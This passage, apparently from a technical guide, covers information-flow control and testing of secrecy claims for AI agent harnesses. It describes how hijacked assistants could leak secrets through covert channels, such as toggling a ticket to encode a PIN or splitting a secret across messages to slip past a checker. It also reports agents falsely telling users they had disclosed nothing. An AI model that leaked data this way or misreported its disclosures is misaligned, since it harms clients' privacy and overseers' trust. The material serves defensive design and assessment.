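Here "branch" is the label of the branch in which the endorsement happens, and "target" is the label the programmer asks for. Suppose the assistant endorses a note labelled ({A}, untrusted) with the target (∅, trusted). If the branch is labelled (∅, trusted), the result is labelled ({A}, trusted). The note is now trusted but still A's secret, even though the programmer asked for a public label. If a stranger's text had determined which branch ran, the branch would be untrusted and so would the result.

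Garby and colleagues call their guarantee that endorsement can't weaken secrecy "insulated TIPNI". They consider an observer who may see data at any level of trust but only up to a certain level of secrecy. TIPNI holds for this observer whatever untrusted inputs an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. Endorsement changes only the trust half of the label, which doesn't affect what this observer may see, so it can't make a secret visible.

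The proof works for any label with two independent halves. Swapping the halves replaces endorsement with declassification, and the proof then shows that releasing secrets leaves integrity intact. If the firm publishes a fact about A, a stranger's bug report still can't affect A's trusted files through that release. The theorem doesn't cover the half of the label that the program deliberately changes, so a firm that uses both endorsement and declassification has the full guarantee for neither secrecy nor integrity.

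### Keeping attackers away from the exceptions

An attacker who can't read a file may still be able to trigger its release. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers described a defence against this called robust declassification. Roughly, an attacker who tampers with the system should learn no more than one who only watches. Untrusted data must not determine whether a release happens or what it contains.

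The swapped LLMbda rule doesn't ensure this. Suppose a stranger's report sends the program into a branch that declassifies A's configuration file. The branch is labelled (∅, untrusted), so the file gets the same label, which is the one the tracker accepts. Integrity is preserved because the file isn't treated as trusted, but the file is now public. The harness therefore needs a separate check that the context is trusted before any declassification. FIDES already makes such a check before it overrides the limit on readers.

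One mistaken endorsement can also lead to others. If a program endorses a stranger's text and then generates code from it, the code runs as trusted and can endorse more of the stranger's data. Garby and colleagues describe a version of endorsement that blocks such chains. It puts a permanent mark on every endorsed value, refuses to endorse anything that already has the mark, and bars generated code from using the basic endorsement command. They have not proved exactly what this guarantees. It also wouldn't have stopped the two successful attacks on Randori, which needed only a single endorsement of a forged bill.

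### Releasing text that reveals nothing

Many refusals block harmless text, such as "fixed, thanks" written after the model has read A's files. A release checker examines the text itself and releases it if it finds no secrets.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built a checker into FlowSeal, which protects private records held by a personal assistant. Code outside the assistant's model intercepts every outgoing call. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. For any other recipient, a separate language model checks whether the message reveals anything from the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". This model receives only the relevant records and the proposed message, not the conversation in which an outsider may have persuaded the assistant to share something.

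Shim and colleagues prove that under FlowSeal, nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unapproved recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The checker is a language model, so it can make this mistake. In their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences.

They also replaced the checker with fixed answers and measured leaks under one of their attacks.

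| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

No task succeeded when the checker always blocked, because every recipient in the test was unapproved and the record owners ignored requests for permission. Nearly all of FlowSeal's usefulness in this test therefore depended on a model's judgement.

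The checker also can't rule out a leak through the choice of message, and neither can any other check on a single run. Shim and colleagues add that an attacker might spread a secret over several messages that each pass the check.

FlowSeal was less successful with disclosures that the owner wanted. When owners were willing to consent to a legitimate request, 32.7% of the requested items got through, compared with 61.0–85.6% under the other defences in that test. The agent also asked for consent less often with FlowSeal. A checker of this kind is best suited to text that reveals nothing. To publish a fact from A's files, the firm needs a rule for that fact.

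### Publishing that A's review is finished

Suppose the firm reviews the security of A's software. Carol keeps a record in A's folder with two entries: whether the review is finished and whether A passed. A has agreed that the tracker may show "A's review is finished" but not the result.

Noninterference at ∅ now fails, as it should, because the tracker depends on something in A's files. A weaker claim remains. Let f(π) be Carol's "finished" entry in run π. For any two runs π and π′:

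if in(π) ~∅ in(π′) and f(π) = f(π′), then out(π) ~∅ out(π′)

The tracker may depend on whether Carol has finished the review, but on nothing else in A's files and nothing in B's. If the model samples its output, the two runs must have compatible probabilities instead of identical outputs, as in TIPNI. Bob can read the tracker, so the guarantee for observers at {B} needs the same exception. The guarantee at {A} needs no exception because Alice can already see the entry.

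The following cases assume that Carol has finished the review.

| What the assistant does | Remaining claim |
|---|---|
| Posts "A's review is finished" whatever the result | holds |
| Posts it only if A passed | fails |
| Posts "finished" if A passed and "complete" if A failed | fails |

A content checker could approve all these messages. To satisfy the claim, the firm has to control who decides to post and who chooses the words.

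1. A small release program reads the "finished" entry and posts a fixed sentence. The model supplies no text.
2. The program runs on a schedule, or a session at ∅ calls it. The assistant that carried out the review must not call it, because that assistant knows the result and could let it affect the decision.
3. Only Carol can change the entry, and she can't change it back.

The last rule prevents an indirect leak. If a hijacked assistant working in A's folder could change the entry, each change would pass the secrecy check, because {A} ⊑ {A}, and the release program would publish it. The assistant could then encode A's alarm PIN by switching the entry on and off, as with the ticket.

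The swapped LLMbda rule would automatically catch the mistake of declassifying the entry inside a branch that depends on the result. The branch label would put {A} back on the value, and the tracker would reject it.

In a very similar APPA scenario, the agent must review a personnel file, log that the review is complete and tell the whole company so without giving details. A child copy of the agent reads the file, and the log entry allows the parent to send the announcement. In APPA's model, parent and child share this log, and its entries have no secrecy label. A hijacked child could therefore reveal the outcome by logging only the good reviews. The firm's version avoids this by taking the entry from Carol.

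The remaining claim limits what the assistant adds to the published fact, but not what readers can work out from the fact itself. Everyone who reads the sentence learns that A is a client. If the firm always reopens failed reviews instead of finishing them, readers can also work out that A passed. The claim still holds, because it compares only runs with the same entry. Carol has to consider such inferences before she agrees to the release.

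### Graded labels

Ordinary labels record that a comment may contain A's secrets, but not how much of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes research on labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. The comment "Fixed, thanks" might get a label of 0.01 bits for A, and the harness could post it without anyone's approval. Researchers could make these estimates by removing or changing a source and seeing how the agent's actions change, or by tracing the source's influence inside the model.

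Graded labels would reduce label creep and let a firm treat a one-word status differently from a copied contract.

A small average leak can hide a rare, large one. Suppose the harness posts anything with an estimated leak below 0.2 bits. An assistant normally posts a fixed sentence, but once in a thousand runs it publishes a random 128-bit key. The average leak is 128/1,000 = 0.128 bits, so the assistant passes. An estimate based on 100 runs would have about a 90% chance of missing the key entirely. Small leaks also add up. A hundred comments at 0.14 bits each could carry 14 bits, enough for A's alarm PIN.

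A firm can set a hard limit on leaks without any estimates by counting the possible messages. If a release program posts exactly one of four statuses at noon each day, the posts can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits a day, even if a hijacked model picks the status. Garby and colleagues apply the same idea to endorsement. If a program endorses only values from a fixed list of n, each endorsement gives an attacker at most log₂ n bits of influence, although they have not yet formally proved this bound for their construction. The method suits categories and yes-or-no answers but doesn't help with account numbers, because the list would be too long for the limit to mean much.

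Estimates are safer when they aren't enough on their own to authorise a release. The harness could keep refusing every comment that fails the ordinary label check and use the estimates to decide which refusals Carol sees first. A bad estimate would then waste some of her time, but it wouldn't cause a refused comment to be published without her approval.

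## Testing a secrecy claim and finding the channels that remain

Suppose the firm tells client A that the assistant keeps A's files secret, and A sends an assessor to check. The assessor can't test that promise as it stands, because it doesn't specify who might learn something or by what route.

### Writing down the claim

A testable version needs at least five parts.

| Part | The firm's answer |
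|---|---|
| Observers | strangers and Bob, who can all read the tracker |
| Secrets | everything in A's files except whether A's review is finished |
| Channels | the wording, order and number of comments and ticket changes, but not their timing |
| Unfinished runs | excused, so the claim is termination-insensitive |
| Trusted parts | the harness, the tools, the labels on the source files and the model provider |

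A secret can leak through a channel that the firm's claim excludes without making the claim false. For example, Bob might work out from the time of a comment whether A's contract has a penalty clause, and the firm would still have kept the promise in the table.

Channels are easy to overlook. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures leaks through tool-call arguments, tool results and execution traces as well as the agent's final answer. If Bob can open the assistant's debugging log, the log belongs in the third row.

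A fault in any trusted part can break the secrecy guarantee, even if the proof about the rest of the system is correct. For example, model providers often cache recent prompts to process repeated text faster. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reply times to show that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches across users, so one customer might learn about another's prompts. The firm's harness can't detect or prevent this. Providers may have changed their systems since, so the assessor should ask how the firm's provider handles caching now.

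The assessor must also check that the firm tested the same configuration that it proved secure. *PACE* proves its theorems for a certified configuration but used a different one in its experiments. The tested configuration can restore a call after one check has blocked it, and can repair a call without rechecking the final version. The low attack rates in those experiments therefore don't measure the certified configuration.

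### Changing only the secret

A paired-run test follows the definition of noninterference. The assessor changes the secret, keeps everything else the same and compares what the observer sees. For the penalty clause, the test has five steps:

1. Prepare two versions of A's contract, one with the clause and one without. Keep the file's name, date and label the same.
2. Before each run, reset the bug report, B's files, the saved notes and the tracker. Use the same model version and settings throughout.
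3. Run the assistant many times with each version, in random order.
4. Record everything the claim says the observer can see, including runs that produce no comment.
5. Compare the two sets of records.

*PACE* states the target as a limit δ on the distance between the two distributions of outputs:

d(outputs with secret s₀, outputs with secret s₁) ≤ δ

This must hold for every pair of secrets and in every context. The comparison uses the raw output, so it covers paraphrased and encoded secrets without requiring a list of the forms a leak might take.

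If the system is deterministic, one pair of runs can refute the claim. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues tested designs for a simple labelled computer by generating pairs of random programs that differed only in their secret numbers. In the first failure, a four-instruction program wrote the number 1, labelled public, to a memory address that depended on a secret. The 1 appeared at a different address in each run, which revealed the secret.

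Their tests found more than 45 deliberately introduced bugs. Checking single steps often worked much better than comparing whole runs, because it exposed mistakes before later instructions could hide them. They also used the tests to work out what a proof would need, then completed a machine-checked proof for their most complex design.

The firm can test its harness in the same way. The assessor replaces the language model with a small program that chooses tool calls by applying a fixed rule to the text it receives. Any difference in the public output of two finished runs is then a definite failure.

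### Ruling out other explanations

With a real model, two sets of outputs can differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes a test using 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a private fact. A program used 33 features of the agents' behaviour, none of which contained the fact itself, to try to tell the two runs in each pair apart. At one stage it was right 56.6% of the time, far more often than chance could explain. But the difference it detected came from how the researchers had assembled the runs. A definitive test would have needed a random order or repeated runs, which is why the third step above has both.

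The assessor can check for such problems by running two batches with the same contract. If the comparison shows a difference, the fault is in the test.

A single suspicious action isn't enough to show a leak either. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents that learned a private fact on one site and then did a task on another. In one case, an agent read that its user belonged to a trade union and then had to register the user for an event without sharing personal details. It could register the user through the union or as an individual. An agent might choose the union option because it always picks the first option, so *AgentTell* varied the secret and also ran the agents without one.

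Agents that held a secret chose the option that revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. In 34.5% of those sessions, the agent falsely told the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing, so an assessor can't rely on the agent's own account.

### Searching for a planted marker

A common shortcut is to put a distinctive string in a secret file and search the output for it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, explain what this can show. In their formal game, a fair coin decides which of two inputs the agent receives. A program called a distinguisher sees the agent's response and guesses the result of the coin toss, b. Its leakage advantage is

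Adv = |Pr(guess = b) − ½|

An advantage of 0 means the distinguisher does no better than chance, and ½ means it is always right or always wrong. The best possible distinguisher has an advantage of Δ/2, where Δ is the statistical distance between the two behaviours. For the assistant that posts "ready" with probability 0.7 or 0.5, Δ is 0.2, so the best possible advantage is 0.1.

Searching for a marker is only one distinguisher. Finding the marker shows that the agent has leaked, but Alpay and Alpay warn that there may still be leakage when the marker is absent, because the agent could have paraphrased the secret or let it influence something else.

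Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, show that a marker search can miss leaks. They gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. The word never appeared in any story. But when a model was shown a secret word and two stories, it picked the story whose writer had been given that word up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One story written by a model given the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument.

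Some results were well below 50%. When GPT-5.4 was told to avoid anything associated with the word, its stories avoided the subject so thoroughly that the guesser was right only 8.8% of the time. Reversing the guesses would have made them right 91.2% of the time. The assessor should therefore look for accuracy that differs from 50% in either direction.

Short jokes showed no leak, largely because the models produced the same few jokes whatever the secret was. This is consistent with the argument for publishing a fixed sentence about A's review instead of letting the assistant write one.

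### What the AgentSecBench results support

In the confidentiality test by Alpay and Alpay, an agent had to summarise one customer's record. The attack added another customer's record, which contained a marked passphrase, and a comment asking the agent to reveal it. Two small Qwen3 models each tried all eight cases.

| Defence | Share of runs that revealed the marker |
|---|---|
| None | 0.188 |
| Delimiters that mark outside text as data | 0.562 |
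| Removing the other customer's record first | 0 |
| All defences combined | 0 |

The harness removed the passphrase before the models could read it, which explains the zeros better than good behaviour by the models does. Alpay and Alpay record this separately as "channel closure". In another of their tests, undefended models never printed a marker that an injected instruction asked for, although they could see it. That zero is evidence only of how these two models behaved in those cases.

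The rates are rough because each defence had 16 runs. The design also tests a narrower property than noninterference, because the two inputs differ by a whole record and an instruction to disclose it. To test whether the passphrase affects the output, the assessor would keep the record and the instruction in both runs and change only the passphrase.

### How many runs to make

Suppose the assessor counts how often the assistant posts "ready" with each version of A's contract. The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n runs for each:

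n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The usual choices are z₁ = 1.96, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| "Ready" with the clause | "Ready" without it | Runs for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | about 93 |
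| 60% | 50% | about 390 |
| 55% | 50% | about 1,570 |
| 51% | 50% | about 39,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. An assessor who makes 93 runs with each version and finds no difference has probably ruled out one of 20 percentage points, but not one of 5.

A small difference can still matter if an observer sees enough comments. Someone who knows that the rates are 51% and 50% can tell which applies with about 95% accuracy after reading 27,000 independent comments about the same contract. The firm should therefore choose the size of the test by estimating how many comments an observer could collect.

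If a search for the marker finds nothing in n independent runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, for example, the marker could still be leaking in about 1% of runs.

Testing many features at once makes false alarms more likely. If the assessor compares 20 independent features at the 5% level and there is no leak, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The assessor should use a stricter threshold or retest any positive result with fresh runs.

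### What needs a proof

A failed pair refutes a claim about a deterministic harness. For an agent that samples its outputs, *PACE* notes that no finite sample is conclusive, though a large difference over many runs can make a leak hard to doubt. If the claim exempts unfinished runs, the assessor must show that the two behaviours are incompatible, not just that their rates differ. They are incompatible if the larger of the two probabilities for each visible outcome, summed over all outcomes, exceeds 1.

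Passing a test can't establish noninterference, however many runs it includes, because it covers only the contracts and bug reports the assessor tried. An assistant might leak only when a contract contains one particular phrase.

A proof can cover every case, but only for the system it describes. Suppose the firm installs an email skill, a package of code and written instructions for the agent. *PACE* gives an example in which the safe and malicious versions have identical code, which sends whatever text the model supplies. Only the malicious version's instructions tell the model to include a password. A proof about the code alone applies equally to both versions, so the harness must keep checking emails from both.

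The firm therefore needs a proof that the harness handles labels correctly for every input. The assessor can then test the proof's assumptions by looking for unlabelled files, tools that bypass the harness and parts of the system that don't track labels, such as CaMeL's retry loop.

### Lampson's bill

Even a careful assessor may not think of every channel. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) pointed out that a program that leaks generally leaves no sign of it, unlike a program that works badly, which gives wrong answers.

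Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's format could reduce the customer data that the program hides in its bill to "a few bits or tens of bits". To remove the hidden data entirely, the customer must calculate the bill from published prices, and the program's owner may only accept or reject it. Companies already use purchase orders this way. Lampson called the method masking, because the customer decides what goes into the channel. The firm's release program for A's review masks the tracker in the same way.

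Lampson divided the possible leaks into three groups, which give the assessor a useful checklist:

- Storage, such as a file or saved note that another program can read later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill or a comment on the tracker.
- Covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

Total isolation would close all these channels, but the program would be of little use. Lampson instead proposed listing every channel and blocking each one, but doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complicated system. If blocking a covert channel adds too much overhead and the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead.

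### Measuring what remains

Capacity limits how much an observer can learn. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) measures it by how much a system's visible output helps the observer guess the secret. Each possible output has a highest probability under any secret, and the sum of these probabilities is the largest factor by which seeing the output can improve the observer's chance of guessing correctly. The base-2 logarithm of that sum is the capacity in bits.

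For the "ready" assistant, the total is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the capacity is log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits.

This measure, unlike an average, reveals the leak when an assistant publishes a random 128-bit key once in a thousand runs. Seeing the output raises the chance of guessing the key from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to about 1 in 1,000, a leak of about 118 bits.

If there are M possible outputs, the capacity is at most log₂ M, even for an agent that makes random choices. The firm can use this to compare two rules for a public ticket:

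| Rule | Possible histories in a year | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may close the ticket once, on any day | 366, including never closing it | about 8.5 bits |
| The assistant may set it to open or closed every day | 2³⁶⁵ | 365 bits |

Under the first rule, a stranger's chance of guessing A's four-digit PIN can rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 366 in 10,000. Under the second, the stranger could learn the PIN in two weeks. Mestel proves that leakage in every deterministic system with a finite number of states grows in one of these two ways, either logarithmically or in proportion to time, and gives an efficient way to tell which. The firm must also count all its tickets together, because their capacities add up.

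### When one bit is enough

A limit in bits doesn't directly measure how much harm a leak could do. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt argues that this gap matters more when the sender and receiver are capable agents. Nothing in particular makes an ordinary program leak the most damaging part of a customer's record. But two agents with similar background knowledge may both recognise which fact would do the most damage, such as whether a company is about to run out of money. They don't need the channel to agree on the question, so it only has to carry the answer, which may be a single bit.

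According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic, so it won't pick out the most harmful fact.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

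The firm can't count on the first two. The note cites evidence, some of it preliminary, that language models can coordinate without communicating. But prompt injection makes such coordination unnecessary, because a stranger's instruction can name the fact to reveal, as in the ticket example.

The third condition is hard to meet for a yes-or-no fact because the entropy is at most 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely, and falls to about 0.08 bits when one answer has a probability of only 1%. A channel that stays below the entropy can still be harmful. The "ready" assistant's 0.26 bits are well below 1 bit, but they raise the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 60%. Schroeder de Witt accepts elsewhere in the note that limiting harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the fact.

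One objection is that this is only compression. Shared knowledge works like a codebook that lets two parties replace a long message with a short one, and theories of channel capacity already allow for any code. Schroeder de Witt agrees, but replies that the danger comes from agents choosing what to keep based on the harm it will do.

Existing theory also addresses part of that reply. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) define maximal leakage as the worst case over every function of the secret, so their limit covers whichever fact a sender chooses. A theorem that Mestel quotes extends the limit to an observer's gains. If gains are never negative, a channel with a capacity of c bits can multiply the observer's expected gain by at most 2ᶜ, whatever the observer wants and even if the sender is strategic.

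But the limit depends on the observer's chance of guessing correctly without the leak, which one bit can at most double. One bit can raise the chance of guessing A's PIN only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, but for a penalty clause with even odds it can raise the chance from 50% to certainty. The objection is right that the mathematics isn't new, but Schroeder de Witt is also right that a small number of bits can give false reassurance.

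The firm should compare how many bits each channel could leak while a fact remains sensitive with how many bits would reveal that fact. It can change the PIN every month, so a slow channel may never leak enough to be useful. The contract is harder to change, and one bit is enough to reveal the clause, so the firm should update public tickets in sessions whose label ceiling prevents them from reading A's contract.
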